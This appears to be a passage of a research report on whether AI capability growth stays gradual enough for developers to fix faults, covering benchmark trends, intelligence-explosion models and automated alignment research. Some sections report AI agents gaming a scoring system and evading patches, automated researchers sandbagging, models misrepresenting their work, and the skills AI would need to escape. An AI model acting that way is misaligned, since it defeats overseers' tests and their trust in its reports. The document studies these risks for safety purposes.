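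A third argument for sudden jumps is that humans are vastly more successful than other apes in some ways, although little evolutionary time separates them. AI Impacts answers that evolution was not selecting for what humans turned out to be good at. If it had been, it could probably have produced humanlike but somewhat less capable animals. AI researchers do aim at the abilities they want, so AI should pass through more intermediate stages.

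### Predicting benchmark scores up to 2024

For AI itself, Shah and colleagues rely on studies of how well researchers can predict benchmark scores from training compute. These studies, the latest from 2024, vary widely in precision. Owen (2024) found that predictions of scores on two broad benchmarks could be off by up to 20 percentage points over a tenfold increase in compute. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error rate across 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Ruan and colleagues (2024) analysed eight benchmarks across many families of models and found a common factor, something like general competence, that rose smoothly as compute grew by a factor of 100,000.

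The paper estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes around 20 months. A developer that had to forecast that far ahead with Owen's 20-point error would need the wider of the two safety margins in the example above.

Scores on individual tasks are harder to predict than averages. Researchers call an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump is no more than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues searched the literature for jumps from chance to above 90 percent, which would let the most concerning risks take developers by surprise, and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made one on Hindsight Neglect, a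 task that researchers had chosen because language models did badly on it.

Both leaps came with at least a roughly tenfold increase in training compute, and new models rarely use ten times as much compute as existing ones. With smaller increases, the developers might have seen intermediate scores. But GPT-3 and GPT-4 were both flagship models, so large steps in compute have sometimes occurred in the systems that matter most.

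### One small jump and a steeper trend

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They were trained with a new method within the existing paradigm, so they are a good test of whether such methods cause jumps.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looked for a change in trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later data. On three measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no external tools, and it included only about a year of data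 from before reasoning models.

The size of the jump can be worked out from Epoch AI's data up to September 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which the best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning trend line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning one at about 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, whereas AI Impacts was looking for jumps of ten years or more.

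The steeper slope has mattered more than the jump. By June 2026 the new trend line had reached 162.0, while the old one would have reached about 143.7. The jump accounts for 4.7 points of the roughly 18-point gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest. For a developer with an eight-week correction cycle, the gain per cycle rose from about 1 point to a little over 2.

After the jump, the frontier advanced in small steps. Eleven models set a new record between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and none beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new rate. However, small jumps would be hard to see in these data. The 90 percent confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 spans 6.5 points, from 159.3 to 165.8. The index also has no natural unit, so a steady rise in it does not prove that usefulness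 or danger grows at a steady rate.

The trend in METR's measure of task length bends in a similar way. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The doubling times below come from METR (2026), and the last column applies them to an eight-week correction cycle.

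| Period | Doubling time | Increase in task length over eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 percent |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 34 percent |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 55 percent |

The earlier estimate of 24 percent per cycle assumed two doublings a year, which is close to the long-run rate. At the most recent rate, the gain per cycle is more than twice as large. But these figures depend on the tasks and testing software used. When METR changed both, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, and GPT-5's time horizon rose 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes, with no change in the model. That increase equals eight weeks of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

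*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data and predicts that capabilities will plateau without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Its forecast diverges from the exponential one in about July 2026. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Those capabilities had therefore not plateaued, though four and a half months is a short time in which to test the forecast.

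The evidence is much weaker for work that computers cannot mark automatically. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier. In METR's November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend from a score of zero, so they would have little warning if models suddenly became good at this. The evidence is also weak for long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR was using before November, so METR could hardly have distinguished a jump from steady growth above that level.

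Progress may have sped up again at Anthropic. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

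The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), argued in November 2026 that this may be the earlier speed-up arriving late. On this account, the 2024 bend came from OpenAI's models, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company's trend would then have one bend and be fairly straight before and after it. The data for single companies are sparse and noisy, but if this is right, such surprises have been infrequent enough to meet DeepMind's second condition.

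The record since 2024 fits approximate continuity well. It gives less reason for confidence that problems can be corrected soon enough, because correction takes calendar time, though Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety work as well.

### Smooth skills and sudden abilities

A general index can rise smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly, partly because of how researchers score tests. Suppose a model gets credit only if all ten parts of its answer are correct, and it gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. Its score is then p¹⁰.

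| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent |

A researcher who saw only the right-hand column might think the ability had emerged suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), whose work Shah and colleagues cite, argued that most dramatic cases of emergence are artifacts of this kind. Most of the possible cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, used multiple-choice scoring or exact matching, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. With measures that gave partial credit, performance rose more smoothly and predictably. A smooth curve can also look like a step when data are sparse, as with only five models spread over a huge range of compute. Ruan and colleagues revisited several abilities that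 others had called emergent and predicted them accurately.

Shah and colleagues find this work useful but admit that it may not support their assumption. People often ultimately care about the all-or-nothing result. For example, a program that is 95 percent correct may not run at all. Researchers may also identify the smooth measure only after seeing the jump, too late to use it as a warning. And developers who learn of new abilities by watching their users will notice them once they are good enough to use, which again depends on the all-or-nothing measure.

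The same arithmetic applies to dangerous plans. In a cyberattack with ten steps, a model that improved from 80 to 95 percent reliability on each step would go from succeeding about one time in nine to three times in five, though its underlying skill would have grown modestly. This is the threshold objection to relying on gradual progress, and Shah and colleagues consider threshold effects the most compelling argument for future jumps. They imagine that some level of coherence in reasoning might give a model qualitatively different abilities "all at once".

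Shah and colleagues reply with the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. This technique outperforms ordinary prompting only in models above a certain size, but the average performance of models using it rises smoothly with scale. Other technologies also have thresholds like this, and they still rarely jump, so Shah and colleagues expect thresholds to have minimal effect on AI progress.

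This is a reasonable answer for general capability, but a weaker one for specific dangers. The historical evidence covers measures that people were trying to improve, and developers are not trying to make their models better at escaping. AI Impacts relies on this distinction in its own reply to the argument from evolution, where it allows that a process can suddenly succeed at things it was not selecting for. The distinction is not sharp, though, because escaping would take many of the same skills as useful work on computers, and developers do train for those.

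DeepMind's tolerance for narrow jumps has a related problem. A weakness elsewhere limits the harm only while it lasts, and a later narrow jump can remove it. Suppose a plan needs four independent abilities, and a model is 95 percent reliable at three of them but only 5 percent reliable at the fourth. The plan works about 4 percent of the time. If the fourth ability alone jumps to 90 percent, the plan works about 77 percent of the time.

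Better measurement can reveal gradual trends behind some of these surprises. Developers can test each step of a dangerous task separately, or run the whole task many more times. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of failing every attempt in a test of 100, and so appearing to lack the ability. With 5,000 attempts, it has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once, which gives the developer a success rate to track from one model to the next. Shah and colleagues recommend larger samples but do not think better measures are a complete solution yet, because many tasks, including writing code, have no straightforward alternative measure that changes smoothly. Developers also have to know which ability to test for.

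### New abilities in models already released

A model can gain abilities after its release without being changed. Users might find a better way to prompt it, or build better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work on a task. Many studies of emergence keep the scaffolding fixed to isolate the effect of scale. Shah and colleagues caution that capability might jump more if researchers included improvements in scaffolding and in post-training, the further training after a model's main training run. Many of these improvements require little compute.

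When a company chooses to adopt a new technique, its staff can test the result first. Shah and colleagues worry more about a technique that outsiders discover and can use with ordinary access to a deployed model. Users everywhere could then suddenly have abilities that have never passed a safety test. Staged release offers little protection because the model may have completed its last stage months earlier.

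METR's change of testing software gives a rough idea of how much ordinary scaffolding matters. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and only two of the five models METR compared, GPT-4o and o3, showed a statistically significant difference in scores. These effects are modest, but METR was not trying to produce a large gain in performance, and someone who was might achieve one.

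If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can retest the model with the new technique, add monitoring or restrict access. It cannot do this for a model whose weights it has published, so that model's safety margin at release has to cover both errors in the company's capability tests and later improvements in how people use the model.

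## Acceleration from automated AI research

Jumps in AI have been rare, but even without them, progress can accelerate until a developer runs out of time to learn from deployment. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord recounts a toy example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems start doing the research behind each doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The entire infinite series of doublings would take four years.

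Each of those doublings takes the same amount of research, so a plot of computer speed against research effort would show no break. A developer with an eight-week correction cycle would also see little wrong for most of the four years, because speed less than doubles in any one cycle until 16 weeks before the end. Over the last two cycles, speed increases without limit.

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research will rapidly increase the inputs to AI development, leaving "very little calendar time" in which to notice and react to problems. While people do the research, research effort grows about as fast as companies can hire, but once AI systems do it, effort grows as fast as the systems improve. If this feedback between research and AI capability is strong enough, it leads to a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems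 improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware.

### The growth model

Shah and colleagues use a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces growth:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of each unit of computing, and t is time. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. On the right, I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and λ measures how much extra input helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. A lower value means they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

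Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, using a fixed stock of computing power. Software that does twice as much with each chip lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The research input is therefore I = cA, where c stands for the stock of computing power, and the growth rate becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β).

When A doubles, this growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

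Shah and colleagues point out two simplifications in the model. It leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which inflates its estimate of growth. It also assumes that companies add no more chips, which lowers the estimate.

The automated workforce could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one benchmark of research tasks with time limits of up to a working day, models used about 500,000 tokens per task. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million full-time researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more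 to run than today's systems.

### What the estimates of r imply

Erdil and colleagues (2024), whose study Shah and colleagues summarise, estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, where they had the best data, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, but the difference from 1 was not statistically significant. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give central estimates of r from about 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with the highest for language models.

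The table uses values of r from both studies, collected by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last two columns apply the growth model, assuming that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of AI training.

| Field | r | Range | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
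|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15 percent longer | Never |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13 percent shorter | 30 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28 percent shorter | 15 months |

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold within about 17 months of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The pace would take nine and a half months to double, then less than eight more to reach ten times today's.

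With the same numbers, the model predicts infinite progress after 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible and that the model must break down before then. The pace of progress might still rise tenfold first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, after full automation, software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching effective limits. A tenfold pace requires an efficiency gain of about 130 times using the language-model estimate, or about 70,000 times using the computer-vision estimate. Both are well within those limits.

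The 17-month figure still depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40. That value means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas economists who use the model usually assume λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on the gap between λ and β.

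The value of r is itself uncertain, as Ho and Whitfill stress. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also collected growth rates for OpenAI since 2022, measured as continuously compounded annual rates: 1.3 for spending on computing, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. Giving computing two-thirds of the weight, the returns are

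r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96,

which is on the other side of the threshold. This measure misses research done outside OpenAI, where inputs have probably grown more slowly, so the true value could be higher. The evidence does not settle whether r is above or below 1.

### An eight-week fix at ten times the pace

If AI progress were ten times faster, a developer who took eight weeks to fix a fault would see 80 weeks of progress, at today's pace, in that time. The fix would then be installed in systems that were much more advanced than the one that failed.

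That may overstate the gain, because the calculation by Chan and colleagues covers only software. Whitfill and colleagues (2025), whom Tadepalli cites, attribute 46 percent of the growth in METR's time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. If software improved ten times as fast and computing power kept growing at its present rate, overall progress would be about 5.1 times as fast (0.46 × 10 + 0.54). Eight weeks would then bring about as much progress as 41 weeks do today. The table shows how much longer the tasks that AI can complete would become during the cycle, at two starting rates.

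| Pace during the cycle | If task length now doubles twice a year | If it now doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.24 times | 1.55 times |
| Software ten times faster, growth in computing unchanged | 3.0 times | 9.4 times |
| All progress ten times faster | 8.4 times | 78 times |

Cheating reappeared in Thaman's benchmark when difficulty doubled, and even the lowest accelerated figure is well above a doubling. To keep the gain per cycle at today's level, a developer would have to shorten the cycle from eight weeks to about eleven days in the middle case and to less than six days in the last.

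### Whether experiments need more computers

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power that an intelligence explosion in software would not supply. How much this limits them depends on whether extra thought can make up for fewer experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely replace experiments with better ideas and better experimental design. If σ is below 1, the shortage of experiments eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

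*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so a large shift from staff to computing would indicate that the two are good substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, high enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible.

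The second approach counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Frontier models kept growing, so a near-full-scale experiment became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. Companies still bought more computing power, which suggests that their researchers could not do without it. The estimate of σ was −0.10 with this approach. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

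Neither result deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, one for each company and year. It also assumes that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption hurts the second approach most, because it implies that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed.

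The disagreement is about whether small experiments predict what works at full scale. Chan and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and AI systems might learn to do this better. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains at high levels of training compute than at low levels, so a laboratory that ran only small experiments might have undervalued it.

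Ho and Whitfill also tried a middle case in which σ is 1. Extra researchers always help in this case, but only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to people, which they put at about a third. This cuts the effective value of r to about a third of its original value, so the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and none of their central estimates stays above 1. The tenfold pace within 17 months therefore depends on compute being a much weaker constraint than this case assumes.

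Even with a compute bottleneck, progress could still be too fast to manage. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula with σ at about 0.83, which means that computing eventually limits research. If research labor and computing have equal weight, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of 2⁵, or about 30. Eight weeks at that pace would contain more than four and a half years of today's software progress. A real, limited workforce would fall short of this ceiling, but a much smaller speed-up could still overwhelm a developer trying to fix a fault, even if it then levelled off instead of becoming an explosion.

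### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The growth model treats a large number of mediocre researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could outdo one of the world's leading AI researchers. He instead divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing on the tasks it can do.

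In this model, an intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips must cover more tasks, and the automated workforce does not grow. Each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli compares how fast AI systems become cheaper to run at a given level of performance with how fast research staff grows. The continuously compounded rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so the return, which is their ratio, is 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is taking over longer research tasks, and gets 3.45. He then runs the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of runs, only the capability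 condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the spread of very noisy estimates. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80 percent of the runs. A rapid rise in what AI can do would therefore not be enough by itself as an early warning. However, his model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which might prevent an explosion, and superhuman judgement about which research to pursue, which might cause one.

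The capability estimate also assumes that people's remaining tasks keep shrinking at a steady rate. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

### Long training runs and larger steps

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and a model must exist before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion overlook it.

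Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time, so the generations have to shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to two years, and capability becomes infinite after two years even if each generation adds only a fixed amount. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite in a finite time, however much each generation adds.

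Ord doubts that generation times can shrink indefinitely. An AI system can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but improving the main training run takes months, and new chip-making technology can take decades. He considers it quite plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over the research, settle into much faster exponential growth once generations could get no shorter, and then level off. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that AI systems improving themselves probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

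This makes the most extreme scenarios less likely, but it does little to help a developer who relies on small steps. Suppose that λ is 1.4, β is 1 and progress starts at the pace Chan and colleagues assume, but the automated workforce improves only every three months, when a new model is ready. After 27 months, software is about 430 times more efficient than at the start. With continuous improvement, it would have reached that level in 17 months. Waiting for new models slows progress, but the steps between them still grow. The first new model is 1.4 times as efficient as its predecessor, and the ninth is 3.7 times as efficient as the eighth, because research speeds up while training runs take as long as before.

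Acceleration can therefore produce large capability gains from one model to the next, even without a jump relative to inputs. Ord lists this among the dangers because larger gains per release would take away society's chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems.

One way to shorten the loop is to use better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that these have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past and could continue to do so. A company can use such a gain to finish the same training run sooner or to train a stronger model in the same time, but it cannot get the full benefit of both. Chan and colleagues suggest another way, continuing to train one model after its main run. Steps would then be smaller and more frequent, and a fix that took eight weeks would have to still work after several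 of them.

Developers may also find it hard to tell whether accelerating progress is heading for an explosion. Ord shows that an AI capability could grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after without ever becoming infinite, though many people would conclude from those figures that an explosion was coming. He also shows that returns measured over a limited period are not enough to tell growth that becomes infinite from growth that never does. He recommends tracking generation times directly.

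### How much of the research AI does now

Companies have automated coding much faster than the rest of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. AI completed a much smaller share of research and development work with only high-level human supervision, though that share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. For the second measure, Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it.

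That rise is fast, but slower than Tadepalli's model implies. In his model, each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. At the rate of growth he uses, that would automate about two-thirds of the remaining work in five months. At Anthropic, the share of work that still needed people fell by only about a quarter, from 99 percent to 74 percent. Anthropic's standard may be stricter, since METR's time horizon requires a model to succeed only half the time, and five months at one company is a small sample. Still, the difference is a reason to suspect his estimate for capability is too high.

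Under Amdahl's law, the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI did 26 percent of research work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already faces this limit because Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

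Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research. Chan and colleagues collect mixed evidence on how well AI does research. One automated system handled a whole project, from the initial idea through the experiments to the written paper, and reviewers accepted the result for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main event. In some situations, AI systems also predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. High benchmark scores also do not always translate into faster work.

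The growth model applies only once AI can do all of this work unaided. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A company that relied on automated researchers would therefore have to check their claims, and human review is already a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

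A smaller acceleration might already be under way, and researchers disagree about how to detect it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's claim that its overall progress would double only if AI helped its staff roughly ten times as much as it does now. If AI currently makes staff four times as productive, that claim implies that doubling progress would take a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research guesses that progress would double once staff worked about five times faster, so a fourfold gain would bring Anthropic most of the way to that doubling.

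It is hard to tell from surveys whether the gain is real. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

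For learning from deployment, acceleration before full automation may be more pressing than acceleration after it. The condition r > 1 describes what happens after full automation, but even if progress only doubled in speed before then, a fix that took eight weeks would have to keep working through as much progress as used to take 16 weeks.

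## Whether correction can speed up as well

If research becomes ten times faster and a fix still takes eight weeks, the fix is applied to a much stronger system than the one that failed. The main reply is that the AI systems that speed up research could also do the safety work, so the fix would take less than eight weeks. Shah and colleagues argue that even if automated research caused a leap in calendar time, the leap would look closer to the trend when plotted against the cognitive labour spent analysing and preparing for it. By this measure, a year's worth of safety research that AI completes in five weeks still counts as a year of preparation.

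DeepMind expects AI tools to first assist its safety researchers, then take on harder tasks, and eventually do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires. It expects elevated risk during this handover, because people will have to make decisions quickly and check research they did not do.

The strength of this reply depends on how much of the correction cycle is work rather than waiting. The table assumes that AI makes the work ten times faster but does not shorten the waiting.

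| Share of the eight weeks spent waiting | New length of the cycle | Progress in that time, if progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 weeks | 8 weeks' worth at today's pace |
| 10 percent | 1.5 weeks | 15 weeks' worth |
| 25 percent | 2.6 weeks | 26 weeks' worth |
| 50 percent | 4.4 weeks | 44 weeks' worth |

The gain per cycle stays where it is now only in the first row. If a quarter of the cycle is waiting, the cycle would still take two weeks even if all the other work were instant, and those two weeks would contain 20 weeks of progress at today's pace.

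OpenAI's repair of its long-running model involved both work and waiting. The company wrote new evaluations and built a monitor, and it also spent several weeks largely waiting as it watched the model after restoring access. A company could find common faults sooner by running more sessions at once, but a fault that appears only on the fifth day of a task still takes five days to appear unless the model itself runs faster.

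### Systems that align their successors

Bootstrapping means using aligned AI systems to help align stronger ones. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify claims that a system is safe, describes developers repeatedly using weaker, trusted systems to build stronger ones, so that no step involves an extreme change in conditions. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes a similar plan. Developers would take the first model able to automate alignment research and align it well enough to do that research safely and productively. They would then give it a large amount of computing power to work out how to align vastly smarter systems.

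In DeepMind's version, the first helpers must be aligned well enough to try their best. This is a lower bar than full alignment, since a helper with minor faults or mediocre judgement could still pass. But it is hard to check, because deliberately poor research can look like an honest failure. Gasteiger and colleagues put their finding on this in the title of a 2025 Anthropic report, *Automated researchers can subtly sandbag*. (Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose.)

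Bootstrapping alignment also needs small steps in capability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which each generation of AI agents works with people to align the next. The hope is that if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to do the research needed to align it. The oversight games that Engels and colleagues ran broadly support this, since oversight succeeded less often as the capability gap between overseer and overseen grew.

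DeepMind's reply therefore still depends on gradual progress, though the capability gap between one generation and the next matters more than the pace over calendar time. Acceleration can widen that gap too, unless training runs get shorter. A developer could keep the steps small by training extra models in between, but this would take time and computing power for models it might not otherwise want.

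### What automated alignment researchers have done

AI can already do some alignment research very well. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weak one. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

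PGR = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result).

A score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. They ran their own experiments and shared results on a forum. They made faster progress when each started from a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas.

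Some of that score may come from overfitting to the test. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and they used this to cheat. They tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. They also worked out correct answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the cheating, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around the patches.

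The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, which is good evidence that the agents had found something real. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own judgement well enough, so the method might still work at that scale. But it would need more research first, so it would not yet help a developer who has to fix this month's model.

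*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well AI agents could reduce ten faults in models that developers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour. The scoring favoured methods that improved every benchmark for the fault, and an automatic check disqualified any that significantly reduced general ability. For all ten faults, the leading method also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

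Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company could afford many attempts.

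The same paper includes a small test of bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples.

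The result is encouraging, but the gap between the two models was small. They scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and at the recent rate of 14 points a year, the frontier moves two points in about seven weeks. If progress were ten times faster, a gap that size would open in about five days, roughly the time Sonnet 5 would need for two rounds of work. Chen and colleagues also used the same kind of audit to guide the agent and to judge the result, and they did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

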